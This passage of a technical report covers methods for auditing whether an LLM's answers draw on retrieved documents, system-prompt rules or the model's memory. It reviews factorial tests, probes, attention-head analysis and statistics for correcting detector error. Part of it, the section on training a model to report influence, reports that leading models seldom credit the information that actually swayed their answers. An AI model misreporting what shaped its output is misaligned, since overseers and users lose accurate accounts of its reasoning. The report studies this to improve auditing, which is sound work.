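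| Documents | Instruction | Follows the documents | Follows memory | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Neutral | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Absent | Only from the documents | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Present | Neutral | 40% | 55% | 5% |
| Present | Only from the documents | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The instruction contains no facts about hotels, yet it raises the documents' share from 40% to 80%. Without documents, it has no effect on that share. The instruction's main effect is therefore 20 points, the average of 0 and 40. The documents' main effect is 60 points, and the interaction is 40. The instruction's separate effects with and without documents are more informative than its main effect, because the average describes neither situation.

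With only two factors, the main effects are also the Shapley values. A Shapley division would therefore credit the instruction with 20 of the 80 points, and a reader could easily conclude that a quarter of those answers came from the system prompt.

The other columns show that, with documents present, the instruction cut answers from memory by 45 points and raised refusals by 5. Without documents, it replaced answers from memory with refusals, a shift of 85 points.

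With 400 questions per condition, the rise from 40% to 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The interaction combines four measurements instead of two, so estimating it as precisely generally takes about twice as many questions per condition. The size of the rise also depends on the starting point. Going from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds of following the documents by six. The same sixfold increase in odds would take a model from 90% to only 98%. An audit should therefore report both rates as well as the difference.

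### Experiments with grounding instructions

*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) comes closest to this design. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 125 questions using facts from Wikidata, a public database. A strict instruction told them to use only the provided facts, while a looser one let them use their own knowledge. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

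| Facts in the prompt | Strict instruction | Looser instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The strict instruction lowered the score by 0.264 when there were no facts but by only about 0.05 when the facts were correct. The smaller figure is doubtful because the strict prompt also required a fixed answer format that the scoring software could parse more easily. When Canedo turned off the software's fallback for free-form answers, an estimated drop of 0.045 became a gain of 0.039. The interaction between the instruction and the facts is large either way, at 0.22 with the fallback and 0.30 without it. Some of it may be due to wording, since the looser prompt without facts seems to have been a plain request to answer to the best of the model's knowledge.

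The study also shows how a comparison can mislead when it omits some of the four conditions. An early version compared correct facts under the strict instruction with no facts under the looser one, so both the facts and the instruction changed. The facts appeared to lower the score by 0.082 on questions that required chaining three facts and by 0.338 on those that required four. Canedo retracted this finding after running the strict instruction in both conditions. The facts then raised the score by 0.268 on three-fact questions and 0.147 on four-fact ones, although the four-fact result comes from only 12 questions and could be due to chance.

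Refusals can make the share of output attributed to documents misleading. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. In one condition, the only document was true but concerned the wrong year, place or person. For example, it gave California's minimum wage in 2016 when the question asked about 2015. The results cover questions that each model had answered correctly without a document, so a correct answer probably came from memory. The researchers then added an instruction to answer only from applicable documents and otherwise abstain.

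| Response | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, from memory | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Wrong, from the document | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |

With the instruction, the models followed the document half as often as before. But the document's share of the answers that followed either the document or memory rose from 34% to 68%, because answers from memory fell even more. Most of the lost answers of both kinds became abstentions. An auditor who left out the abstentions would wrongly conclude that the instruction made the models rely more on a document that didn't apply.

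The instruction also lowered accuracy when the document was correct, from 98.7% to 91.3%. Wang and colleagues point out that the instruction combined several requirements, so the results do not show which one was responsible.

Instructions to follow a document may work better than instructions to disregard it. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight model configurations a document that contradicted a known fact. When told to answer only from the document, they followed it in 95% to 99% of cases and never gave the true answer. When they were told instead to answer from their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still frequently gave the document's answer, with high confidence. The study had no neutral version of these single-message prompts, so it cannot show how much each instruction changed the models'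 usual behaviour.

Some models hardly respond to the wording of instructions about retrieved text. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 200 questions. The model answered 12.0% correctly when told to use the retrieved text and 12.5% when told to use it only if it helped. It answered 19.5% correctly without any retrieved text, so adding the text lowered accuracy under both instructions.

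### Choosing the comparison text

An instruction's measured effect depends on what replaces it. Suppose the travel assistant's auditor tries four changes to the instruction "answer only from the documents". With the original instruction, the documents' share was 80% (these numbers are also invented).

| Change | Documents' share | Drop from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording with the same meaning | 76% | 4 points |
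| Deletion | 45% | 35 points |
| Replacement with a neutral sentence | 40% | 40 points |
| Reversal, "answer from your own knowledge" | 15% | 65 points |

Deletion shows what would happen if the company dropped the rule. If training has already taught the model to prefer documents, the rule is redundant and deleting it will have little effect, even though the model would have obeyed the opposite rule.

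A neutral sentence keeps the prompt's length about the same, but a truly neutral one is hard to write. For example, "The documents appear below" may encourage the model to use them. Trying several candidates is a sensible check, because if the results vary widely, at least one of the sentences is affecting the answers.

Reversal measures the whole range between two opposite rules, here from 25 points below the neutral sentence to 40 points above it. It shows how far an operator can steer a model, but it overstates the original rule's effect. Rewording estimates how much of the measured effect depends on the exact words. Without facts, Canedo's first version of the strict instruction scored 0.035 and the second scored 0.019, so both suppressed answers from memory almost completely.

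The effect of an operator's instruction also depends on the rest of the system prompt. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested oper instructions alone and inside a realistic prompt of about 200 words, with conflicting instructions elsewhere in the input. The longer prompt weakened operator instructions that were strong alone and sometimes strengthened weak ones. It also made models more likely to follow whichever instruction came last, by about 25 percentage points in one model. The cause is unclear because the added text changed the prompt's length, content and realism together. An auditor should therefore test a rule inside the system prompt that the company uses.

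Instructions that never mention sources can also change which sources a model uses. *Lost-in-the-Later* found that asking models to reason step by step did not reduce their reliance on memory and made them miss more of the later parts of the supplied text. Demonstrations can have similar side effects. In one case, four demonstrations more than doubled how often Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory.

### Removing one component at a time

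A system prompt usually contains many rules, and an auditor may want to know which one matters most for a given answer. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, included a test of this kind. A separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, splits a prompt into three components by meaning, so a component can be a fact, a rule or a required unit. The software removes each component in turn and calculates a flip rate:

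flip rate = (1/K²) Σ_i Σ_j [a_i ≠ b_j]

Here a_i is the i-th of K answers to the full prompt, b_j is the j-th of K answers to the shortened one, and the bracket equals 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. The component with the highest flip rate is the correct label. The tested model then receives the prompt and the three components and must predict which removal would change its answer most.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to work out how many hours two people would need to finish a 360-piece puzzle together if one placed four pieces a minute and the other placed two. The prompt also told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model did not follow that instruction and answered "1" all five times.

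| Component removed | Answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
| Request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The model wrongly predicted that the instruction to give a smaller number would matter most. The flip rates are also an imperfect guide to what produced the answer. The puzzle's size and the working speeds determine the correct answer, yet removing them changed only one answer in five, because the model's guesses were mostly correct by chance. The single answer of 30 suggests that the ignored instruction can still have an effect once the request for hours is removed. Removing components one at a time cannot detect such an interaction.

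Random variation also raises flip rates. In the invented hotel test, suppose each answer independently has a 40% chance of following the documents under the neutral text and an 80% chance under the instruction. If one answer is drawn from each condition, exactly one of the two would follow the documents in 56% of pairs. The same would be true of 48% of pairs drawn from the neutral text alone. The instruction doubles the documents' share but raises the flip rate by only eight percentage points, and the flip rate does not show the direction of the change. Where answers vary between runs, an auditor should also report the flip rate for repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

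Six leading models scored an average of 0.81 out of 1 at predicting the most influential component. This probably overstates their skill, since ties count as correct. By default the benchmark generates only one answer per prompt, so every flip rate is 0 or 1, and if no removal changes the answer, any prediction is right. Three smaller open models scored within 0.03 of always choosing the same option. Training on the task raised GPT-OSS-20B's advantage over that baseline to 0.14 but left Llama-3.1-8B's near zero.

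### Factual notes and behavioural rules

Some system prompts also contain facts, such as a hotel's opening hours or a company's refund period. An auditor can use counterfactual substitution to measure how much of the output comes from these facts, as with retrieved documents. Zeng and colleagues added a note to an arithmetic problem that gave a person's weight as 497 pounds when the other figures implied 498. The correct total was 623, but GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten, although both had predicted that the note would not change their answer. Claude Opus 4.7's answer changed in only three of ten runs. The note was in the user's message, but the same test works for a note in a system prompt.

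Behavioural rules contain no facts about the topic to trace in the output. *Context-CoT* (2026) uses a recipe for system instructions that explicitly keeps the two apart. Each instruction sets the model's role, the evidence it may use, the answer format and a fallback reply, and the recipe forbids facts about the topic. For such instructions, the size of their effect is more informative than their share of the output. An auditor could report that, within the company's full system prompt, replacing a specified neutral sentence with the rule raised the documents' share from 40% to 80% and refusals from 5% to 10%.

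Many real instructions contain both information and a rule about using it. For example, an instruction to add a 12% booking fee to a 200-euro room contains a number and a rule for applying it. To test the number, the auditor changes 12% to 15%. If the quoted price rises from 224 to 230 euros, the percentage came from the system prompt, and the auditor can give that prompt a share of the price using the audit's chosen method. To test the rule, the auditor keeps the 12% but tells the assistant to mention the fee only when a customer asks. If the assistant then quotes 200 euros, the rule determined whether the price included the fee, and the auditor should report that effect separately from the number's share.

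## Reading the source from the model's internals or its own report

Each change to the booking fee takes a new run to see its effect on the price, and dividing one answer among several sources can take dozens of runs. Two other methods avoid most of them. A classifier can estimate the source from the numbers the network computes while it writes the answer, or the auditor can ask the model where the answer came from. Either method has to improve on detectors that use only output probabilities, the best of which reached an AUROC of 0.79. Both need example answers with a known source, for training or at least for checking, and researchers have defined that source in incompatible ways.

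### A probe trained on one source at a time

At every layer, a transformer represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. Ordinary answers are poor training data for a probe that predicts an answer's source, because nobody knows which source produced them.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, get around this by leaving the model only one source. Their pipeline, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages:

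1. Software picks up to three names from each passage, such as Henry III from a passage on the Battle of Evesham.
2. It tests whether the model can produce the name without the passage, using three kinds of prompt. One success is enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knows the name, a second model deletes every mention of it from the passage, so the answer has to come from memory.
4. If the model doesn't know the name, the name stays and the second model deletes a different one, so the answer has to come from the passage.
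5. The second model adds an unfinished sentence that calls for the name, and the tested model completes it.

This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main probe is a logistic regression on a weighted average of the layers:

p = σ(w · Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ + b)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, α_ℓ is the weight the probe learns for that layer, and w and b are its other learned parameters. The function σ turns the result into a probability that the answer came from memory.

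Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes. On articles kept out of training, the probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 from the first token of the completion and 0.94 to 0.96 from the last token of the name. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so they could infer some of the labels from the wording, but far from all of them.

The probe also transferred to other data without retraining, though some of these tests are harder than others.

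| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions the model could answer only from the passage | 92% to almost 100% correct |
| Questions with no passage | 96% to almost 100% correct |
| Known facts with an irrelevant passage | 92% classified as memory |
| Passage that contains the answer's words in an unrelated context | 72% correct |
| Passage that contradicts a known fact | Macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |

A rule that only checked whether the prompt contained a passage would get every question right in the top two rows, but it would not work when the passages are irrelevant. The drop from 92% to 72% suggests that the probe partly detects whether the answer's words appear in the prompt, although nobody checked that every passage in the 72% test was unrelated. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, fell to 54% on the same test. In the conflict test, the main probe beat an earlier one that researchers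 had trained on conflicts. However, the main probe's macro-F1 for one model was only 0.37 on questions about companies, a subject that AttriWiki hardly covers.

### Pure samples and mixtures

AttriWiki contains no cases like Stockholm, where the model could answer with or without the passage. Brink and colleagues tried the probe on questions of this kind, and it classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the passage. They argue that the probe must therefore detect more than whether the model has stored the fact. That seems right, but nobody knows what percentage of the answers actually came from the passage.

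A pollution sensor calibrated only on pure samples has the same weakness. Suppose it measures how much light the particles on a filter absorb, and a microgram of traffic soot absorbs ten times as much as a microgram of steel-mill dust (an invented ratio). The sensor can distinguish pure soot from pure dust without error. But in air with equal masses of each, soot causes 10/11 (91%) of the absorption, so the sensor reports traffic. Similarly, a document may leave a stronger trace in the hidden states than memory does, even when both contribute to the answer.

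A laboratory can recalibrate the sensor with mixtures weighed out in known proportions, but an auditor can't do the same for an ordinary transformer because nobody can prepare an answer that is 30% document and 70% memory.

If the probe is well calibrated, an output of 0.7 means that about 70% of its training examples with similar hidden states had answers that came from memory, not that memory supplied 70% of this answer.

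### A trace of pretraining

Computational Reality Monitoring uses a different label, whether the model met a document during its training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, named it after a theory of how people distinguish things they have perceived from things they have imagined. The model runs once with the document and once without it. At each layer, software subtracts one hidden state from the other and reduces the difference to a single number:

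t_ℓ = (h_ℓ with document − h_ℓ without document) · v_ℓ

v_ℓ is the direction along which these differences vary most in a calibration sample. A logistic regression then uses the numbers for about ten to twenty layers to predict whether the document was in the training data.

The method reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine model variants, each tested on 250 Wikipedia passages. Standard measures based on the probability the model assigns to the document's text reached at most 0.60. On a set of books, the method reached 0.84 to 0.97 across three models. On a third benchmark, MIMIR, it did no better than chance.

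Yu and colleagues state that the method does not certify the source of any single output. A model can draw on a passage in its prompt even if that passage was also in its training data, and a passage that was not in the training data may still lead the model to recall related facts. A high score therefore suggests only that memory could have supplied the answer, as does a successful no-context baseline.

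Even the "seen" and "unseen" labels are uncertain. The "seen" passages come from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but all the tested models came out years later, so their training data probably included many of the newer pages too. The classifier may partly be detecting the age of the text. Matching the passages by topic changed the AUROC by no more than 0.06 but does not control for age. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure on MIMIR to a difference in where its two groups of texts came from, which is puzzling because such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart.

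They say a necessary next step is to run experiments that force the model to use one source. AttriWiki provides labels from this kind of experiment, but only by removing the other source.

### One attention head as a pointer

Each attention layer contains dozens of heads, and each head computes its own set of weights over the earlier tokens. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that matter when a model copies its answer from a text. They made 1,000 questions with two altered texts each. One text replaced the correct answer with a false one, for example by placing Seattle's Space Needle in New York. The other replaced the city with a dash, so the model could answer only from memory.

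To test a head, they also ran the model on a corrupted prompt about something else and copied that head's output into the normal run. If the original answer became much less probable, the head mattered. Corrupting about ten heads together was enough to reduce the average probability of answers from the text to less than 0.05. Disrupting answers from memory required corrupting more than 30 heads, and the network's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, contributed more to those answers.

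One of the heads that mattered for copying concentrates its attention on the answer's location in the text. For each token of the answer, a method called AttnAttrib records the sentence to which this head attends most, then returns the sentences with the highest weights. This needs no extra run. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions may require linking several facts, its F1 score was 0.57 to 0.59 for questions with one step and 0.36 to 0.43 for questions with five. The benchmark's labels mark the passage that contains the answer, which is closer to support than to provenance.

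The head attends there even when the answer comes from memory. When a dash replaced the city and the model answered "Seattle", the head still attended strongly to the dash. In the Stockholm case, it would probably attend to a sentence in a document whichever source the model used. An assistant could use the method to choose which sentence to cite, but the method can't show that the sentence produced the answer.

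Basu and colleagues then amplified the attention to that position in a few layers, and the model switched to answering from the text in 92% of the cases where it had answered from memory. A model can evidently attend to a passage without basing its answer on it.

### Asking the model

When a model reports the source of its answer, it could be inventing a plausible one after the fact. It might only check whether the document contains the answer, as an entailment verifier does. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context or Knowledge* by changing what the model had available after it answered but before it reported its source.

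They used the key-value cache. For every token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When a later token attends to earlier ones, the network compares it with their keys to set the attention weights, then mixes their values in those proportions. Software stores the keys and values to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. Keys and values can depend on everything that came before, so the words "What is the capital of France?" leave different numbers in the cache after a document about France than after one about snow.

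The experiment used up to 155 simple facts and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model was instructed to use any relevant document, even a false one. It read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to report whether its answer came from the document or its own knowledge.

| Document | Expected answer | Expected report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | Document |
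| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | Document |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | Own knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | Own knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which both the answer and the report matched the table, which ensured that any later change in the report came from their edit. Between 92% and 100% of runs passed this filter, except that one model passed only 81% to 82% of the time with irrelevant facts. Most of those failures were refusals to answer.

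First they removed or replaced the document's part of the cache after the model had answered. None of the four models ever changed its report. A model that had answered "Tokyo" from a document still reported the document as its source after an irrelevant sentence replaced it, although the model could quote the new sentence when asked. Inserting a supporting document after an answer from memory didn't change the report either.

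Then they left the document alone and replaced the cached question and answer with those from another run, which had an identical question and answer but a different document. Every eligible report switched to match the run that supplied the cache. Copying from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. With longer Wikipedia paragraphs, 97% to 100% of reports matched the run that supplied the cache.

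So the models' reports relied on something the network had stored while it processed the question and wrote the answer, not on checking the document again. An auditor should therefore ask for the report in the original conversation, with the documents still in place, because pasting only the question and answer into a new chat would discard that stored state.

None of this shows that the reports are accurate. The filter removed every run with an unexpected report before the test began, so the 100% measures the edit's effect on the remaining reports, not how often models report correctly. The expected reports are correct only if the answer "Paris" came from the supporting document, but the models already had that answer in parametric memory. The cached trace may record that a relevant document was available, that the model used it, or both.

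The best evidence for use comes from two of the smaller models. Afendulev and colleagues averaged the difference in cached values between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents, then added or subtracted it while the model was answering. This switched 51% to 85% of answers to the other source, even against the instructions. Making the same adjustment after the answer reversed nearly all the reports. The state behind the report is therefore somehow connected to the choice of source. But because the adjustment comes from documents that differ in relevance, it's unclear whether that state reflects a relevant document being available or being used.

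### Training a model to report influence

In *Context or Knowledge*, a model that answers "Paris" with a supporting document should report the document. In *Did the Model Use That?*, the right report for the same answer is "none", because the model would have said "Paris" anyway. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, define a piece of information by its influence, which is an impact. They take one answer with the information in the prompt and four without it:

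- The information is influential if the answer agrees with it and at most one of the four other answers does.
- It is non-influential if the answer disagrees with it, or if at least three of the other answers agree with it.
- If exactly two of them agree and the original answer does too, the researchers drop the case.

The model must end its reply with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". Balanced accuracy averages how often the model credits influential information and how often it leaves non-influential information uncredited. A model that always or never gives credit scores 0.50.

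Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions in which the user suggested an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% of the suggestions that were influential, and GPT-6.1-sol credited 17%. GPT-5.5 did best, crediting 55% of influential suggestions but also 23% of non-influential ones. GPT-5 mini credited influential and non-influential suggestions at similar rates, 71% and 65%.

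Zhou and colleagues then trained smaller open models with a method called CREDIT. They kept each model's own reasoning and answer, replaced only the final line with one that matched the influence label, and trained the model on the result. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after training.

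| Type of information | In training? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.89 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 → 0.81 | 0.81 → 0.92 |
| Answer tag in the question's metadata | No | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.64 → 0.85 |
| User who claims expertise | No | 0.68 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.85 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 |

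The test for retrieved passages used a separate benchmark of science questions with passages that argue for a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 across three training runs. Before training, the model credited nearly every influential passage but also 65% of the non-influential ones. Training cut that share to between 21% and 38%.

Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because it learned to credit either the user or nothing. Training a model to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning did not improve the final line that the user sees, which stayed at 0.50 while the reasoning scored 0.74.

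The trained Qwen3-8B failed most clearly on notes in the system prompt. When the note gave an answer labelled as a grading key, the model credited only 28% of influential notes. The request had mentioned information from the user, documents and passages, so Zhou and colleagues added the system prompt to that list, but the rate rose only to between 34% and 37%. When a plainer note just stated the answer, the model almost always followed it, even when the answer was wrong, but credited the note in only 2% of influential cases.

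A lack of training examples may explain this, but the training also lacked metadata tags and claims of expertise, and the model improved on both. Nobody has yet tried including system-prompt notes in the training. The experiment also covered only notes that supply facts. For behavioural rules, removing parts of the prompt one at a time remains the more direct test.

Attribution is also less reliable when information is redundant. When Qwen3-8B's answer agreed with information it didn't need, the trained model wrongly credited that information in 19% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the answer disagreed. An auditor who asks about Stockholm should expect some false credits.

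### Access and cost

The methods differ in what an auditor must be able to see or change.

| Method | Needed to set it up | Needed for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki probe | Hidden states, about 10 hours on one graphics processor and a few dollars of calls to the second model | Hidden states from the original run |
| Computational Reality Monitoring | Hidden states, and documents whose training status is known | Hidden states with and without the document |
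| AttnAttrib | The ability to copy activations between runs | Attention weights from one head |
| Asking an untrained model | Nothing | One more message in the same conversation |
| CREDIT | The ability to train the model, and four extra answers per training question | The text of the reply |

The cache experiments needed even more access because they edited the network's stored state, but they tested self-reports and don't need to be repeated in every audit. Brink and colleagues note that each model needs its own probe, and usually a new one after an update.

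A travel company that rents a commercial model usually sees only the model's text and perhaps some token probabilities. It can ask the model about its sources or run the question again without the document. Zhou and colleagues found that one such run reproduced their influence labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, compared with 0.79 to 0.90 for the trained models' reports on user suggestions. The 0.97 is somewhat inflated because the extra run was one of the four used to determine the label. But where the company can remove the information cleanly, a single rerun is still likely to be more reliable than asking the model.

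## Validating and reporting shares in an audit

Every method of estimating shares can be wrong, and for an ordinary answer nobody knows the true shares, so an estimate can't be checked against them. Air-quality modellers have the same difficulty because, as Shu and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure which sources produced the ozone in the air. Modellers therefore test their methods by running them on artificial data with known shares and by having many teams analyse the same data.

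### Tests on shared data

*A new methodology to assess the performance and uncertainty of source apportionment* (Belis, Karagulian and colleagues, 2015) describes a two-round European exercise.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Real particles from St. Louis | Simulated particles for Milan |
| Organisations taking part | 16 | 21 |
| Sets of results | 22 | 25 |
| Reference shares | Average of the participants' own results | Known from the simulation |
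| Estimates that met the target | 85% | 89% |

The target was a standard uncertainty of 50%, so for a source that contributes 10 µg/m³, a typical error of 5 µg/m³ is acceptable. Over both rounds, 87% of the 344 estimates met this target. Belis and colleagues consider this accurate enough for managing air quality, but it would be a poor basis for dividing a payment. The first round is also weaker evidence than the second, because agreement with the participants' average does not rule out an error they all share.

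Small sources were the hardest to measure. Salt made up about 1% of the simulated particles, and more than half of the estimates of its share were far off, mostly too high. Belis and colleagues treat 1% as roughly the smallest share these methods can measure. An auditor who reports that 1% of claims came from memory should show that the method works for shares that small.

The teams also tended to be overconfident. In the second round, they reported an average uncertainty of 13%, but their estimates for the same source typically varied by 45% from team to team. Results from teams using the same software varied nearly as much as the results overall, which suggests that the choice of analyst mattered at least as much as the software. Belis and colleagues, however, conclude that the analyst's judgement had a limited effect on average.

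A later exercise with 40 groups compared receptor models with simulations of emissions and weather, which rely on entirely different data. Belis, Pernigotti and colleagues report in *Evaluation of receptor and chemical transport models for PM10 source apportionment* that 83% of the comparisons met the target for a source's average contribution over the whole period, but only 25% to 34% met the target for its contribution over time. A method can therefore estimate an average adequately and still be unreliable for any particular day.

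Averages can also hide disagreement. FAIRMODE's *Source apportionment Tagging and Brut Force* compares contributions with impacts for transport in the Po Valley. The two differed by more than 75% for ammonium in the particles, but by only 4.5% for total particle mass.

### A protocol for language models

The protocol below adapts these tests to language models and is not an established procedure.

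The auditor first builds a collection of answers with known shares. For example, 900 answers could concern invented hotels, so that only the documents can supply the facts. Another 100 could concern facts the model knows. The prompts for these would include irrelevant documents, so that the method cannot identify answers from memory by the absence of documents. A sound method should attribute 10% of the facts to memory. Repeating the test with 10 answers from memory in 1,000 shows whether the method can measure a share of 1%. This collection is easier to apportion than real output because it contains no answers that either source could have supplied.

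Next, the auditor applies two methods with different assumptions to the same answers. Both methods must measure the same quantity, because otherwise a disagreement may not indicate an error. Thunis and colleagues advise modellers to compare contributions with impacts only for pollutants that behave linearly, and not to compare increments with either. For a language model, counterfactual substitution and deletion can disagree about Stockholm without either being wrong. The auditor should compare them on facts that the model cannot produce without the documents, where they should agree. A detector trained on the results of substitution tests does not count as a second method, because it inherits their errors.

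Agreement is also less convincing if the auditor chose favourable cases. Shu and colleagues compared ozone methods on two days when both of their atmospheric simulations closely matched the measurements. That choice kept errors in the simulations from obscuring the comparison, but the methods may agree less well on ordinary days. An auditor should therefore draw the questions at random from the assistant's logs.

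An additivity test removes two sources separately and then together. In the swimming-pool example, removing the documents lowers the probability by 0.3 and removing the instructions lowers it by 0.2, but removing both lowers it by only 0.4. The interaction is therefore −0.1, a quarter the size of the joint effect. If the interaction is clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs, the auditor should not show the impacts as slices of a pie chart. The auditor also has to check individual questions, because positive and negative interactions can cancel out in the average.

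The report then needs a residual, a category for whatever the listed sources do not explain. Leaving it out can distort the shares, as ammonium nitrate shows. Of the 80 grams in a mole, 46 come from the city's nitrogen dioxide, 17 from the region's ammonia, and 17 from oxygen and hydrogen in the surrounding air. When the air is a separate source, FAIRMODE's presentation gives shares of 58% for the city, 21% for the region and 21% for the air. Dividing the air's share equally between the city and the region gives them 68% and 32%, while tagging by mass gives them 78% and 22%.

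For an assistant, the residual includes earlier turns of the conversation, tool outputs and claims that the test cannot decide. The undecided claims alone can make the share from memory very uncertain. Abbas and colleagues report that 13.3% of Qwen2.5-14B's decided claims came from memory, but about 124 of its 544 records were undecided. The share across all records would be 10% if none of the undecided ones came from memory and 33% if all of them did.

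Finally, the auditor repeats the audit with new false values and reworded questions to see how much those choices affect the results, and has a second analyst repeat it to see the effect of personal judgement. Abbas and colleagues used one set of false values and had the model always pick the most probable token, so their intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of claims.

The interval must also allow for claims that are not independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when it used GPT-5.4 to judge whether 65,704 pairs of peer-review items from different reviewers were similar. It calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of the 82 reviewed papers, not of individual pairs, because pairs from one paper resemble each other. An auditor can sample whole conversations for the same reason.

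### When flagging an answer pays

A company might want to flag each claim that seems to come from memory, so that customers check it. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed claim cost c. If the company flags a fraction b of all claims, and a fraction P of those flags are correct, the gain over flagging nothing is

gain = b[Pc − (1 − P)] = b[P(1 + c) − 1]

The precision, P, is the share of flags that are correct. The gain is positive only if P is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues achieved was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, 45 of every 100 flags would be correct and 55 false, for a net loss of 10 if the errors are equally bad.

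A missed claim may well be more harmful than an unnecessary check. If it costs three times as much, the break-even precision falls to 0.25. At that ratio, the best flagging policy reduced costs by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B but had no benefit on three of the six models. The largest reduction was 46%, also on Qwen2.5-14B, but it required a cost ratio of five to one and flagging 35% of the claims. Customers who see flags that often may stop checking them.

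Precision is low partly because few claims come from memory. Suppose 91 of 1,000 claims come from memory and the other 909 come from documents. A detector that flags 70% of the claims from memory and 15% of those from documents makes 64 correct flags and 136 false ones. Only 32% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies most claims of both kinds correctly.

The auditor can still estimate the overall rate from the same 200 flags, because that requires knowing how many flags are false but not which ones.

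### Correcting a rate for detector error

Sensitivity, q₁, is the fraction of claims from memory that the detector flags. Specificity, q₀, is the fraction of claims from documents that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate of claims from memory is r, the fraction flagged is

p = r q₁ + (1 − r)(1 − q₀)

Solving for r gives

r = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade answers. The correction fails if q₁ + q₀ = 1, because the detector then flags both kinds of claim equally often.

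With 20% of claims flagged, a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.85, the corrected share r is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%, less than half the uncorrected 20%. If the specificity is instead 0.82, r falls to 0.02/0.52, or 3.8%. At a specificity of 0.80, r is zero, and below that it is negative, a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit these claims.

An error of three percentage points in the specificity therefore more than halves the estimate, and errors of that size are likely. The auditor has to measure q₁ and q₀ on calibration cases, claims whose source is already known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

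variance of r = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + r² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

Here n is the number of claims in the audit, m₀ the number of calibration cases from documents and m₁ the number from memory. With 1,000 claims, 200 cases from documents and 100 from memory, the 95% margin of error is about 9.5 points, so the result of 9.1% has an interval from 0% to about 19%. Auditing more claims would barely help, because the margin would stay above 8 points even with an unlimited number. Three quarters of the variance comes from the specificity, so the auditor should add calibration cases from documents. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

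The detector may not be worth using. If the auditor ran the substitution test on 300 randomly chosen claims, the same number of labelled claims as the calibration uses, and counted the results, the margin would be about 3 points. Abbas and colleagues tried to avoid labels by fitting two overlapping groups to the detector's scores, but this greatly overestimated the rate. Even with 150 labels, the error was 4.2 points, about half of Qwen2.5-7B's rate.

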